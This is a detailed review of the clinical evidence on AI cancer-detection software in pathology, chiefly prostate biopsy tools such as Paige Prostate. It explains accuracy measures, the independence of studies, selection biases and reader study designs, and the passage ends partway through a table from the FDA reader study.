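# Independent clinical validation of AI pathology tools: the evidence on cancer-detection errors and speed of diagnosis

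## How cancer biopsies are diagnosed and what the software does

AI pathology tools analyse scanned images of tissue and mark areas that may contain cancer. A pathologist, the doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue samples, then reviews the marks and judges whether those areas are cancerous. The companies that sell these tools say that pathologists who use them miss fewer cancers and that patients get a diagnosis sooner. Most of the clinical evidence concerns prostate biopsies, and a smaller part concerns lymph nodes removed from people with breast cancer. How much the software can help depends on how biopsies are diagnosed without it and how often pathologists get the diagnosis wrong.

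### The path of a prostate biopsy

A prostate biopsy consists of cores, thin cylinders of tissue that a doctor removes with a needle, either through the rectum or through the skin in front of it (the transperineal route). The British standard for handling the cores is the Royal College of Pathologists guideline *Dataset for histopathology reports for prostatic carcinoma* (Oxley, Colling and colleagues, 2024). It requires right and left cores to arrive separately, with a record of how many there are. The cores are thin and tend to curl or break, so laboratory staff flatten them, for instance between foam pads, before embedding them in a block. If a block holds more than three cores, it is very hard to work out later how many contained cancer.

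Staff then cut thin sections from at least three depths of the block, because a small cancer can appear at one depth but not the next. They stain the sections with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that colour cell nuclei blue and most other tissue pink, and keep spare sections in case the pathologist wants another stain. In a digital laboratory, a scanner then captures the glass slide as thousands of small tiles and stitches them into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan that a pathologist reads on a screen and software can analyse. A typical file is one to two gigabytes (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*).

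Pathologists seem to lose very little accuracy when they read slides on a screen instead of through a microscope. In *Digital pathology for reporting histopathology samples, including cancer screening samples*, Azam, Tsang and colleagues (2024) had pathologists report 2,024 cases both ways, at least six weeks apart. They estimated that a pathologist's two reports agreed on everything that mattered for the patient's management 99.95% of the time. The cases came from breast, gut, skin and kidney, so the result is only indirect evidence about prostate biopsies.

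The pathologist examines the shape of the glands and the nuclei of the cells that line them, and checks for an outer layer of basal cells. Benign glands normally have this layer, which cancerous glands have lost. Basal cells are hard to tell from their neighbours with the standard stain, so when a small area looks doubtful, the pathologist orders immunohistochemistry (IHC), an extra stain that uses antibodies, in this case to mark basal cells. Glands with a clear basal layer are almost never cancer. Glands without one may still be benign, since several harmless conditions can also cause its loss, so the pathologist still has to judge the shapes of the glands.

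A prostate biopsy usually leads to one of four diagnoses: benign tissue; prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (PIN), which is abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the glands; adenocarcinoma, the common form of prostate cancer; or atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a suspicious finding that falls short of a cancer diagnosis. ASAP has no clear criteria, so how often it is diagnosed varies. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASAP rates in the Articulate Pro study of three English hospitals ranged from 2.9% to 9.2% of cases, depending on the hospital and the phase of the study.

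If there is cancer, the pathologist grades it by giving each area a Gleason pattern number, in practice from 3 to 5, that rises as the glands lose their normal structure. The pathologist then adds two of these numbers. The two numbers also determine the Grade Group, a scale from 1 to 5 for how aggressive the cancer looks. Grade Group 1 is 3+3, Grade Group 2 is 3+4, and Grade Group 3 is 4+3, where the worse pattern takes up more of the tumour. A sum of 8 is Grade Group 4, and 9 or 10 is Grade Group 5. The grade strongly influences treatment. Men with low-grade cancer can often choose active surveillance, which means regular monitoring instead of immediate surgery or radiotherapy.

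A pathologist who is unsure may ask a colleague for a second opinion, and some departments have a second pathologist check every new cancer diagnosis. The pathologist then authorises the report. Turnaround time, measured in hours or days, runs from when the laboratory receives the specimen to this authorisation. Urologists, oncologists and pathologists then meet and use the report to decide which treatments to offer.

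One patient's biopsy usually fills several slides. The 1,613 cases in Articulate Pro came to at least 14,000 slides, or about nine each. Researchers can therefore count results by slide or by case (a patient's whole set of slides), and the two counts can differ greatly.

### How often pathologists miss cancer or disagree

In many missed prostate cancers, the biopsy needle never touched the tumour. *Management of Benign Findings Following Local Anesthetic Transperineal Prostate Biopsy* cites false-negative rates below 15–20% for transperineal biopsies and up to 30–35% for those through the rectum. Software that reads slides can only help when the cancer is on the slide and the pathologist overlooks it or mistakes it for something else.

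Misses of that sort are much rarer, at least among specialists. In *Errors in prostate core biopsy diagnosis in an era of specialisation* (2020), eight specialist uropathologists reported 2,600 biopsies over three years. A second pathologist checked each new cancer, and colleagues reviewed all the biopsies for the treatment meeting. The false-negative rate was 1.8% and the false-positive rate 0.06%, against 1.5% and 0.4% a decade earlier. The false-negative rate rose even though fewer cancers were missed, most likely because it is calculated only from biopsies without a cancer diagnosis, which had become a smaller share of the work. If so, 1.8% represents about 17 missed cancers, rather than the 47 it would represent as a share of all 2,600 biopsies.

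The choice of which errors to count affects the error rate even more than the denominator does. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) describes two older reviews of prostate biopsies. In the review by Oxley and colleagues, a check of 4,192 biopsies changed the diagnostic category of 146, but only 32 of those changes were upgrades to cancer, 22 of them from benign. Kronz and colleagues found 87 errors among 3,251 patients. Only 15 of these would definitely have changed the patient's care, and another 17 might have. The error rate in the Kronz review is therefore 2.7% if all errors are counted, or 0.5% if only those that would definitely have changed care are counted.

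*Diagnostic significance of reassessment of prostate biopsy specimens by experienced urological pathologists* reports that specialists at one hospital re-read biopsies from elsewhere and found an overlooked area of cancer in 79 of 1,325 cases (6%). These areas averaged 0.71 mm in length, and finding them changed the patient's highest Grade Group in one case.

Some of these "misses" may not be mistakes. The Royal College of Pathologists (2021) published advice in its Bulletin that when one core clearly contains cancer, a tiny, low-grade suspicious area in another core affects only the number of positive cores. The pathologist can reasonably call that area suspicious and skip the extra stain. An auditor who re-reads the slide with more time and stains could still record it as a missed cancer.

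Miss rates also depend on the mix of cases reviewed. In *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies*, pathologists re-examined the earlier biopsies of 87 men who had since been diagnosed with cancer. If missed cancers were common, one would expect to find them in this group. The pathologists found two, both tiny and both Gleason 3+3. Both were among the 43 men whose earlier report had found no malignancy, so the miss rate is 2% of the whole group or 5% of those 43 men.

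Pathologists disagree about grade far more often than about whether cancer is present. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Browning and colleagues cite values of 0.4 to 0.5 for general pathologists grading prostate cancer and 0.6 to 0.7 for specialists, and their own study pathologists scored 0.63 in an exercise before the study. After surgery, pathologists can grade the whole prostate, which partly checks the biopsy grade. Among 210 men in the re-reading study above, the grade after surgery matched the outside hospitals' biopsy grade in 35% of cases and the specialists' biopsy grade in 50%. Some of the remaining mismatches occur because the needle samples only a small piece of the gland.

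Across pathology as a whole, Evans and Snead cite a review of 116 studies in which the median rate of disagreement between the first report and a second pathologist's review was 18.3%, or 5.9% for major disagreements. The reviewers found 81 different definitions of "major". A vendor can therefore cite a published baseline error rate anywhere from well under 1% to almost 20%. The low figures come mostly from specialist centres, but most prostate biopsies go to pathologists who are not specialists. The software may therefore have more errors to catch in an ordinary hospital than in the places that publish their error rates.

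### How the software turns a slide into a flag

Detection tools are neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples. One way to train them is to have pathologists outline every patch of cancer on every training slide, but this is slow and expensive. Paige, a New York company, trained its prostate software more cheaply, using slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and their pathology reports. The reports supplied one label per slide and did not show where the cancer was.

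Multiple instance learning makes this possible. The program cuts the slide into small tiles, and the network gives each tile a score. Every tile should score low if the pathologist reported no cancer, and at least one should score high if the pathologist reported cancer, though the label doesn't identify which one. In the basic version of the method, the program compares the highest tile score with the slide's label and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After many thousands of slides, the tiles that score high are the ones that look like cancer, because no other rule fits all the labels. Since the labels are pathologists' diagnoses, the software can also learn habits that run through their reports, such as calling a certain borderline pattern benign.

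The network gives each slide a score, but a pathologist needs something closer to a yes or no, so the maker sets a threshold and the software flags slides that score above it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The software would not flag a slide that scores 0.4. If the maker lowered the threshold to 0.3, the software would flag that slide, along with some cancers it had been missing and some harmless slides. No threshold removes this trade-off, so a maker who reports only the share of cancers found leaves out the share of harmless slides flagged.

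Paige Prostate is the product with the most evidence behind it. Its maker, Paige, is now owned by the health-data company Tempus. The detection module labels each slide as suspicious or not suspicious, and on a suspicious slide it puts a crosshair on the spot with the strongest evidence of cancer. It has no separate label for ASAP. Another module estimates the Gleason patterns and measures the tumour. The main competitor to Paige Prostate is Ibex's prostate tool, which appears in the literature as Galen Prostate or Prostate Detect and displays suspicious areas as a heat map. Visiopharm makes a tool that finds metastases (deposits of cancer that has spread) in lymph nodes. Much of that work is searching, because a lymph node slide can be a large expanse of normal tissue with one very small deposit in it.

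Hospitals can use such a tool in two ways. In a second read, the pathologist makes a diagnosis before seeing the software's output. The US regulator approved Paige's detection module for this use. In a concurrent read, the pathologist can see the output while making the diagnosis. With a second read, researchers can easily count changed diagnoses because they have the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis, but the software can hardly save reading time when the pathologist has already read everything. A concurrent read might save time, but it leaves no unassisted diagnosis of the same case, so researchers have to compare against other cases, either from before the software arrived or from pathologists working without it.

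### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Take 1,000 slides, 200 of which contain cancer, and run an imaginary detection tool on them.

| | Cancer on the slide | No cancer on the slide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the slide | 190 | 80 | 270 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of samples with cancer that the software calls positive, here 190 of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of samples without cancer that it calls negative, here 720 of 800, or 90%. A pathologist at work knows whether the software flagged a sample but not whether the sample contains cancer, and so needs to know how likely the software's result is to be right. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged sample contains cancer, here 190 of 270, or 70%. The negative predictive value is the chance that an unflagged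 sample is free of cancer, here 720 of 730, or 98.6%.

Predictive values change with the share of slides that contain cancer, even if the software stays the same. Many studies use enriched sets, which contain more cancers or more difficult ones than routine work. If 500 of the 1,000 slides had contained cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 90% and a negative predictive value of 95%. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that predictive values from enriched sets may not apply to routine practice.

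Counting results by case instead of by slide can also make the same software look better at finding cancer and worse at clearing benign tissue. A cancer that shows on four slides counts as found if the software flags any one of them. But a single false flag also makes a whole benign case a false positive. If software wrongly flags one benign slide in ten and its errors are independent, a benign biopsy of nine slides has a 61% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors probably cluster in certain patients, which would lower that figure.

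All these figures also depend on the reference standard, the diagnosis that the study treats as correct. This may be the original report or the diagnosis of an expert panel using extra stains. Researchers must also decide how to classify ASAP. In Articulate Pro, Browning and colleagues counted it as positive, along with cancer, so software that found every cancer but did not flag an ASAP case would still have a false negative.

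### Claims that need separate evidence

Reviews and sales material often conflate different claims. *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (El-Khoury and Zaatari, 2025) credits Paige's detection module with reducing false negatives by 7.3% in one passage and with raising pathologists' sensitivity by 7.3% in another. These are different results. If pathologists miss 100 of every 1,000 cancers, reducing misses by 7.3% leaves 93 missed, while raising sensitivity by 7.3 percentage points leaves 27.

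The claim that the software helps find more cancer on slides is the easiest to test, but the result may mean less than it seems to. The extra cancer can be a fraction of a millimetre in a man whose other cores contain extensive cancer, as in most of the re-reading results above. To claim fewer wrong diagnoses, a study has to count errors by case and include those the software introduces, such as when a pathologist follows a false flag. To claim better treatment, it also has to show that the new diagnosis changed a treatment decision and that the patient benefited. Diagnosing more very small, low-grade cancers could even do harm if it led to unnecessary surgery.

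Speed of diagnosis can mean reading time or turnaround time. Reading time is the seconds or minutes a pathologist spends looking at a slide or case, while turnaround time runs from the laboratory's receipt of the specimen to the authorised report. El-Khoury and Zaatari write that Paige's software lowered "diagnostic turnaround times" by 65.5%. That figure seems unlikely to be turnaround time as defined here, because the software doesn't shorten fixing, cutting, staining or scanning. It could shorten turnaround in other ways, for example if pathologists ordered fewer extra stains and didn't have to wait for them, but a study of reading time wouldn't measure that saving.

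### Six levels of efficacy

Browning and colleagues place their results on a six-level scale, which they take from Evans and Snead. It goes back to Fryback and Thornbury, who proposed it in 1991 for medical imaging. Applied to a cancer-detection tool, it looks like this:

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Does the software work reliably? | Reproducibility, error rate |
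| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How well does it classify slides by itself? | Sensitivity and specificity |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change the pathologist's diagnosis? | Diagnoses with and without the software |
| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | Does it change decisions about the patient's care? | Changes in treatment or follow-up |
| 5. Patient outcome | Do patients do better? | Survival, illness, quality of life |
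| 6. Societal efficacy | Is it worth the cost to society? | Economic analysis |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Highly accurate software may change few diagnoses if pathologists were already finding the same cancers, and a changed diagnosis may not change the treatment. Evans and Snead judge that researchers mostly report pathology tools at level 2. Radiology has had AI products for longer but is not obviously further along. Van Leeuwen and colleagues examined 100 of these products on the European market and found that 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence and only 18 had any at level 3 or above.

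The scale has no separate level for speed. Reading time and turnaround time might affect costs (level 6), or outcomes (level 5) if a quicker report led to earlier treatment, but researchers would have to show the connection.

A study's design limits which level it can reach. A test of the software alone on stored slides can reach only level 2. A reader study, in which pathologists read the same stored slides with and without the software, can reach level 3, though the pathologists know that no patient is waiting for the answer. Yousef and colleagues also describe silent deployment, where the software runs on a hospital's incoming cases and nobody sees the output. This is a good way to find technical faults and measure accuracy on ordinary work. To find out whether the software changes turnaround time or patients' care, researchers have to let pathologists use it on real cases and compare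 the results with those of diagnosis without it.

### Degrees of independence

The maker of a tool has an interest in the result of a study and can influence it at many points: which slides go into the test set, which pathologists take part, what the tool is compared with, which numbers appear in the abstract, and whether the study is published. Company studies can still be useful, since somebody has to test a product before hospitals can buy it and that is usually the maker, but it helps to know how involved the company was.

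A study should be called independent only if the software's maker had no part in its design, analysis or writing. At one extreme, the maker does all three and also pays for the study. More often, hospital doctors lead the work and the maker contributes money, free software or some of the authors. In other studies the maker helps to plan and install the system but stays out of the analysis. At the other extreme, a hospital obtains the software and does everything else itself.

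Articulate Pro was partly independent of Paige. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care funded it, and an Oxford pathologist with no direct financial relationship with Paige led it. Paige was the industrial partner on the funding application, helped design the study and worked on the manuscript. One author worked for Paige during the study, and another still did when the paper was published. Browning and colleagues state that the company had no part in analysing or interpreting the data.

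## Tests of the software alone on stored slides

The simplest way to test a detection tool is to run it on slides from a hospital archive that pathologists have already diagnosed. Researchers scan the slides and count how often the software's output agrees with the reference standard, which is either the original report or an expert panel's diagnosis. This measures the software's standalone accuracy, because pathologists don't work with it during the test and its output doesn't change any patient's report. Standalone accuracy is cheap to measure and useful to regulators (the US files on the Paige and Ibex tools both contain standalone figures), which is probably why so many studies measure nothing else.

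A network can learn a laboratory's stain colours or its scanner's quirks along with the appearance of cancer, so a test on slides from the hospital that supplied the training data (internal validation) tends to overstate its accuracy. External validation uses slides from hospitals that supplied no training data.

Researchers must also decide how to handle disagreements between the software and the reference standard. Sometimes the software is right, so re-reading those slides is fair. But if experts re-read only those slides, the software's score can only stay the same or rise. An apparent false positive may turn out to be a real cancer, while a cancer that both the pathologist and the software missed still counts as a correct negative because nobody re-reads that slide.

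### Paige Prostate at Yale and in Brazil

Two 2021 papers with "independent" in their titles tested early versions of Paige Prostate far from the New York hospital that supplied its training slides. The first, *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (Perincheri, Levi and colleagues, 2021), used 1,876 cores from 118 consecutive patients at Yale. The reference standard was the original diagnosis, for which Yale's pathologists had read three stained sections of each core and ordered extra stains when needed. The researchers scanned only the middle section. A core counted as positive if it contained cancer or atypical glands, including ASAP.

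The abstract gives a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 99.3%, but both were lower in the first count, when the software missed 46 of 489 positive cores (90.6% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 34 of 1,387 negative ones (97.6% specificity). The researchers then removed 16 of the missed cancers because the scans were unreadable, mostly out of focus. They counted another 19 misses as correct because the suspicious tissue did not appear on the scanned section. Both steps make sense for testing whether the software recognises cancer that is visible in the scan. A hospital would still want to count the unreadable scans, especially as the software gave a quality warning for only seven of the 16.

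The corrections to the false flags are harder to accept. Two specialists re-read the 34 flagged cores without knowing the software's result, and if either saw atypical glands, the flag counted as correct. This changed 16 flags to correct. They then looked again with the software's mark on the image and changed six more. Nobody re-read the 1,200 or so benign cores on which the software and the report agreed, except for 22 controls, one of which looked atypical to one of the specialists. A single core is weak evidence, but if the other benign cores were similar to the controls, the same rule would have added dozens of misses by the software.

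The software found no cancer that Yale's pathologists had missed. That is not very surprising, since a specialist reads most prostate biopsies there and doubtful ones go to a conference.

*Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) covered 100 consecutive patients at the Instituto Mario Penna in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. Each man had biopsies from six regions of the prostate, and the researchers had results for 579 regions after losing some to scanning and file problems. Two pathologists re-read the slides, and their joint diagnosis became the reference standard if it matched the software's output. If it didn't, the laboratory cut more sections and used IHC to settle the diagnosis. The researchers also did IHC on 113 slides on which everyone had agreed, a check the Yale study did not include, and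 found no errors.

By region, sensitivity was 99% and specificity 93%. By patient, the software flagged all 50 men with cancer but also 11 of the 50 without it, a specificity of 78%.

The study is best known for the extra cancers the software found. Of 39 regions that the software flagged but the two pathologists had called benign, 11 contained cancer or a lesion that needed follow-up. Da Silva and colleagues count four patients whose diagnosis would have changed to cancer, one of whom already had ASAP in another region. Four in 100 is high compared with the miss rates from specialist centres. However, all four cancers were small and Grade Group 1, so these patients would probably have had more imaging or active surveillance. An expert in urological pathology who looked at the scans called one of the four malignant and wanted IHC before deciding on the other three.

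Da Silva and colleagues also estimate that the software would cut diagnostic time by 65.5%, but nobody timed a pathologist using it. The researchers measured how long pathologists took per slide without the software (about two minutes on a screen), then simulated a department where pathologists read only the 200 regions that the software had flagged. The estimated saving is the share of regions they would not read (379 of 579). El-Khoury and Zaatari's figure for "diagnostic turnaround times" almost certainly comes from this simulation. Da Silva and colleagues concede that scanning and processing might lengthen the turnaround of benign biopsies.

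In the Yale data, if pathologists had read only the cores with a flag or a quality warning, they would have read 589 of 1,876 (31%). They would have missed 14 cores with cancer, nine of them on bad scans that had triggered no warning, and at least two patients with cancer would have received a benign report.

Neither study was strictly independent. At Yale, the hospital's doctors chose and scanned the slides, made the original diagnoses and re-read the disagreements. Paige received the images and ran the software, and its employees co-wrote the paper. In Brazil, the local doctors supplied the slides and the readings. Both they and people who had designed the algorithm took part in the planning, analysis and writing. An outside statistician ran the analysis using definitions agreed in advance, and Paige had no direct access to the combined data until the team had closed them to further changes.

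### Wider tests before 2025

A good result at one hospital may not hold at another, so Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues tested HALO Prostate AI, from the US company Indica Labs, at five departments in Germany and Austria (*An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, 2023). The test set had 5,922 sections from 423 patients. Specialists reviewed every core to set the reference standard, and the team fixed the software's threshold beforehand.

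Across the test sets, sensitivity ranged from 0.971 to 1.000. Specificity ranged from 0.875 to 0.976, so the software wrongly flagged between about one in forty and one in eight benign slides, depending on the set. It flagged at least one slide from every patient with cancer. It also flagged up to 13 slides per set on which the first pathologist had missed cancer, though all of those patients had already been diagnosed from other slides. Indica Labs employees were among the authors, and one of the five departments, Cologne, had supplied a small part of the training data.

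McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024) published the widest summary from this period, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology: a systematic review and meta-analysis*. They searched the literature up to June 2022 and found 100 studies of AI diagnosis of any disease from whole-slide images. They estimated a mean sensitivity of 96.3% and specificity of 93.3% from the 48 studies with usable data.

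These two numbers are hard to interpret because the 48 studies cover diseases from prostate cancer to lymphoma, and some count slides while others count small image tiles, which no pathologist diagnoses separately. Results also varied by specialty. Models for gastrointestinal tissue averaged 93% sensitivity and 94% specificity, those for urology 95% and 96%, and those for breast 83% and 88%. Among studies that reported the size of their test set in slides, the median was only 113.

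The quality of the studies is a bigger worry. McGenity and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 studies had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias, or with doubt about whether the results apply to practice. Of the 48 studies used for the pooled figures, 42 had a high or unclear risk of bias from how the researchers chose their cases. Often the researchers had not taken consecutive or random cases, or did not explain how they had chosen them. Some papers did not make clear whether the test set included slides used in training.

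Newer reviews have not replaced these figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Diagnostic Pathology* (2026) covers 13 studies and rates most of them at moderate risk of bias, mainly because they were retrospective and lacked external validation. In *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology*, Fathima, Narendran and colleagues (2026) repeat McGenity's numbers without calculating a new average. They also list the Brazilian study as a prospective study of 1,200 cases, but it was a retrospective study of 100 patients. Errors like this are a reason to check reviews against the original papers.

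### External tests from 2025 and 2026

*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. The team ran GleasonAI, software from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, on biopsies that laboratories across Sweden had prepared between 1998 and 2015. None of these laboratories had supplied training data. The team published its plan in advance as *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The software's developers co-wrote the 2026 paper.

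Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, tested the Karolinska software on harder cases, using only slides for which the original pathologist had needed IHC to reach a diagnosis. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a product from the Singapore company Qritive on slides from several Indian hospitals.

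In *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens*, Yeldir, Uzel and colleagues (2026) took a tool that the company Virasoft had trained on needle biopsies and tested it on chips of tissue that surgeons remove, with an electric loop or a laser, to relieve an enlarged prostate. This tissue occasionally contains unsuspected cancer. Qritive and Virasoft employees co-wrote the papers on their companies' products.

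| Study | Test set | Counted by | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 10,366 cores from 1,028 Swedish men with prostate cancer | Core | 96–97% | 92–93% |
| Blilie and colleagues | 510 slides that had needed IHC, from Norway, France and Switzerland | Slide | 90–94% | 83–96% |
| Saraf and colleagues | 150 selected slides from India | Slide | 100% | 93% |
| Yeldir and colleagues | 368 consecutive patients in Istanbul | Patient | 94% | 76% |

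In a side analysis of the Swedish study, the software gave each man a single grade based on all his slides. It graded 58 of 965 men as benign, although all of them had been diagnosed with prostate cancer. Ji and colleagues think this group probably includes some false negatives.

Many papers lead with a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random slide with cancer scores higher than a random slide without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (2025) reports that prostate tools routinely exceed 0.98. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not measure how many cancers the software misses or how many slides it falsely flags. On Blilie's difficult slides, the AUC was between 0.951 and 0.993, but the software missed 6% to 10% of the cancers at the default threshold.

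Blilie and colleagues also tried much lower thresholds. With these, the software missed no cancers, and pathologists could have skipped IHC on 21% to 44% of the slides, depending on the site. But a hospital would have to choose its threshold before knowing which slides contain cancer, and might not choose one that works as well.

There is less recent evidence on gastrointestinal biopsies, and most of it concerns research models. *Subspecialty-Specific Foundation Model for Intelligent Gastrointestinal Pathology* (2025) reports that a model called Digepath was 99.16% accurate at distinguishing two kinds of poorly differentiated cancer in the upper gut. This is useful because pathologists usually need IHC to tell them apart, but it does not measure how often the model misses cancer.

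### What lowers accuracy at a new hospital

*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a 2025 study protocol, states that external tests on varied data are scarce and often show reduced performance.

Scanners differ in colour, sharpness and resolution, and laboratories differ in how thickly they cut tissue and how strongly they stain it. A pathologist adjusts automatically to a pinker slide, but the colour change alters every pixel a network receives. Tolkach and colleagues scanned some of the same slides on two machines and found that accuracy changed somewhat, but not alarmingly. A slide's age can matter too, because stains fade. Ji and colleagues compared GleasonAI with two general-purpose networks that other groups had trained on many types of tissue. All three graded cancer about equally well on recent slides, but on older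 slides the two general-purpose networks agreed less with the pathologist.

Artefacts cause both missed cancers and false flags. Blurred scans hid cancers at Yale, and many of the cancers that HALO missed were in badly cut or damaged tissue. In Istanbul, heat damage and torn tissue led to false flags.

Most other false flags come from benign tissue that resembles cancer. Of the 27 regions that Paige Prostate wrongly flagged in Brazil, 15 showed atrophy, in which benign glands shrink and can look like small cancerous ones. Inflammation and adenosis (crowded but harmless small glands) also caused false flags in other studies. Pathologists find these mimics difficult too, so it may be reasonable for the software to flag one for a second look, but checking it takes time and perhaps an extra stain.

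Rare tumours are a problem for the software because its training slides contain few of them. Two of the five readable cancers that Paige Prostate missed at Yale were of the foamy gland type, whose cells look harmless, although the software flagged at least one other cancer of this type. One answer is to train software to flag any abnormal tissue, including diseases that were not in its training slides. *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026) summarises a test of this approach on gastrointestinal biopsies by Dippel and colleagues. The best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtler changes.

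Makers can reduce these losses by adjusting the software to each laboratory, but then the test no longer measures how the software performs without adjustment. Tolkach and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study by Pantanowitz and colleagues, who calibrated a different prostate tool on some of the outside hospital's slides before testing it on the rest.

### How the choice of slides raises accuracy

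Saraf's perfect sensitivity shows how the selection of slides can raise a result. Of the 109 slides with cancer, 38 were Grade Group 5, usually the easiest to recognise as cancer, and only four were Grade Group 1. Nearly half of the Yale patients with cancer had nothing worse than Grade Group 1. Software tends to miss small, low-grade tumours, as it did in both of the Istanbul misses, and Saraf's test set contained hardly any. The team also excluded slides with serious staining or scanning faults, and all the slides came through the same supplier and the same model of scanner as the training slides. Even without these limitations, finding no misses in 109 slides is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

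The Karolinska software found 96% to 97% of cancers on ordinary Swedish cores, but 90% to 94% on slides difficult enough that pathologists had ordered IHC. The hospitals also differed, so the difficulty of the slides may not account for the whole drop. Still, a maker could get a better figure without changing the software by leaving out difficult slides.

Researchers sometimes have a defensible reason to exclude slides. Tolkach and colleagues reported 75 slides with atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) separately because nobody could say whether they contained cancer. The software flagged between 54% and 75% of them, depending on the test set. The headline sensitivity therefore excludes some of the slides on which a pathologist would most like help.

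A test set can also lack the patients needed to answer a question. All the men in the Swedish study had prostate cancer, so the study cannot show how often the software would flag a man who has no cancer, even though it includes thousands of benign cores.

### From slides to patients

That is a serious gap, because false flags add up over a patient's slides. Suppose the software has a specificity of 95% per slide and a patient without cancer has ten slides. If errors on different slides are independent, the chance that the software flags none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. About 40% of such patients would therefore get at least one false flag. Reducing that share to 10% would require a specificity of about 99% per slide. With the range of specificities that Tolkach and colleagues found, the share would run from 22% in the best test set to 74% in the worst.

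The two Paige studies show roughly how much the clustering of errors lowers these figures. At Yale, where specificity was 97.6% per core and patients had about 16 cores each, the formula predicts that 68% of cancer-free patients would have no flag. The actual figure was 81% (26 of 32). In Brazil, the formula predicts 65% and the actual figure was 78%. Some patients with false flags do have cancer in another core. This was true of 23 of the 28 Yale patients with a flag on a core that the pathologist had not called cancerous or atypical.

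In Istanbul, where patients had about nine slides each, the software flagged 113 patients, and only 33 of them had cancer. Cancer was present in 0.8% of patients with no flagged slide, 14% of those with one and 44% of those with three or more. A department could use the number of flagged slides to decide which cases to read first.

The effect of a false flag depends on how the hospital uses the software. If the software provides a second read, a false flag means another look and perhaps an extra stain. If the hospital wants to skip full review of the biopsies that the software clears, false flags limit how many it can skip. Da Silva and colleagues calculate that at least 60 of every 100 patients could go without a full review, but they assume that 12.1% of patients have cancer, a rate from US population statistics. Men who have a biopsy are much more likely than that to have cancer. In the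 study's own sample, half of the patients had cancer, and the software cleared 39 of 100.

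## Reader studies of pathologists with and without the software

Saraf and colleagues tested the software alone, and they concede that their results cannot show how pathologists would use, change or reject its markings. Reader studies can show this because they compare the diagnoses that the same pathologists make with and without the software.

### How reader studies work

Most reader studies have a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which several pathologists each read the whole set of slides with and without the software. Researchers want results that apply to other pathologists and slides, so they have to treat both as samples, and a study needs enough of both. If one pathologist read 10,000 slides, the result would be precise for that pathologist but a poor guide to anyone else. With 100 pathologists and only ten slides, one odd slide could swing the result. The statistical methods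 for this design estimate how much the software's effect varies between pathologists and between slides, and widen the confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) to allow for both.

The two reads can be done back to back or weeks apart. In a sequential design, the pathologist records a diagnosis, sees the software's output, and then keeps or changes the diagnosis. This closely copies a second read, and it removes the noise that comes from pathologists sometimes diagnosing the same slide differently from one week to the next. However, the pathologist looks at every slide an extra time, which might catch some cancers even without the software. Pathologists who know that help is coming may also take less care the first time. As with any second read, the software can save little reading time because the pathologist has already read the slide.

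In a crossover design, each pathologist reads the slides once with the software and once without, usually in random order. A washout period of weeks between the sessions gives them time to forget the slides. This design suits concurrent reads and allows a fair comparison of reading times. However, the results are noisier because some diagnoses would have changed between sessions anyway. If everyone starts without the software, improvement from practice can also be mistaken for a benefit of the software.

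### The study behind the FDA authorisation

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI pathology system, Paige Prostate. The FDA's main evidence that the software helps pathologists was a sequential reader study run by Paige. The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics hosts online, gives the fullest account of the study.

Sixteen pathologists took part, 14 generalists and two specialists in urological pathology, with 2 to 34 years of experience. Each read 527 slides from 527 patients, 171 with cancer (including eight with ASAP) and 356 without. About half the cancer slides were included because the tumour measured 0.5 mm or less. Paige left out slides with scanning faults that made them hard to interpret. The reference standard was the original report from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital that had supplied the software's training slides.

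For each slide, the pathologist answered "cancer", "no cancer", or "defer" if they wanted extra stains, more sections or a colleague's opinion. The pathologist then saw the software's output and answered again. Pathologists had no IHC and saw only one slide per patient. The FDA counted a deferral as a positive result, so it was scored as a detection on a cancer slide and a false positive on a benign one.

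| Average pathologist's answers | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| **171 slides with cancer** | | |
| Cancer | 129.3 | 137.1 |
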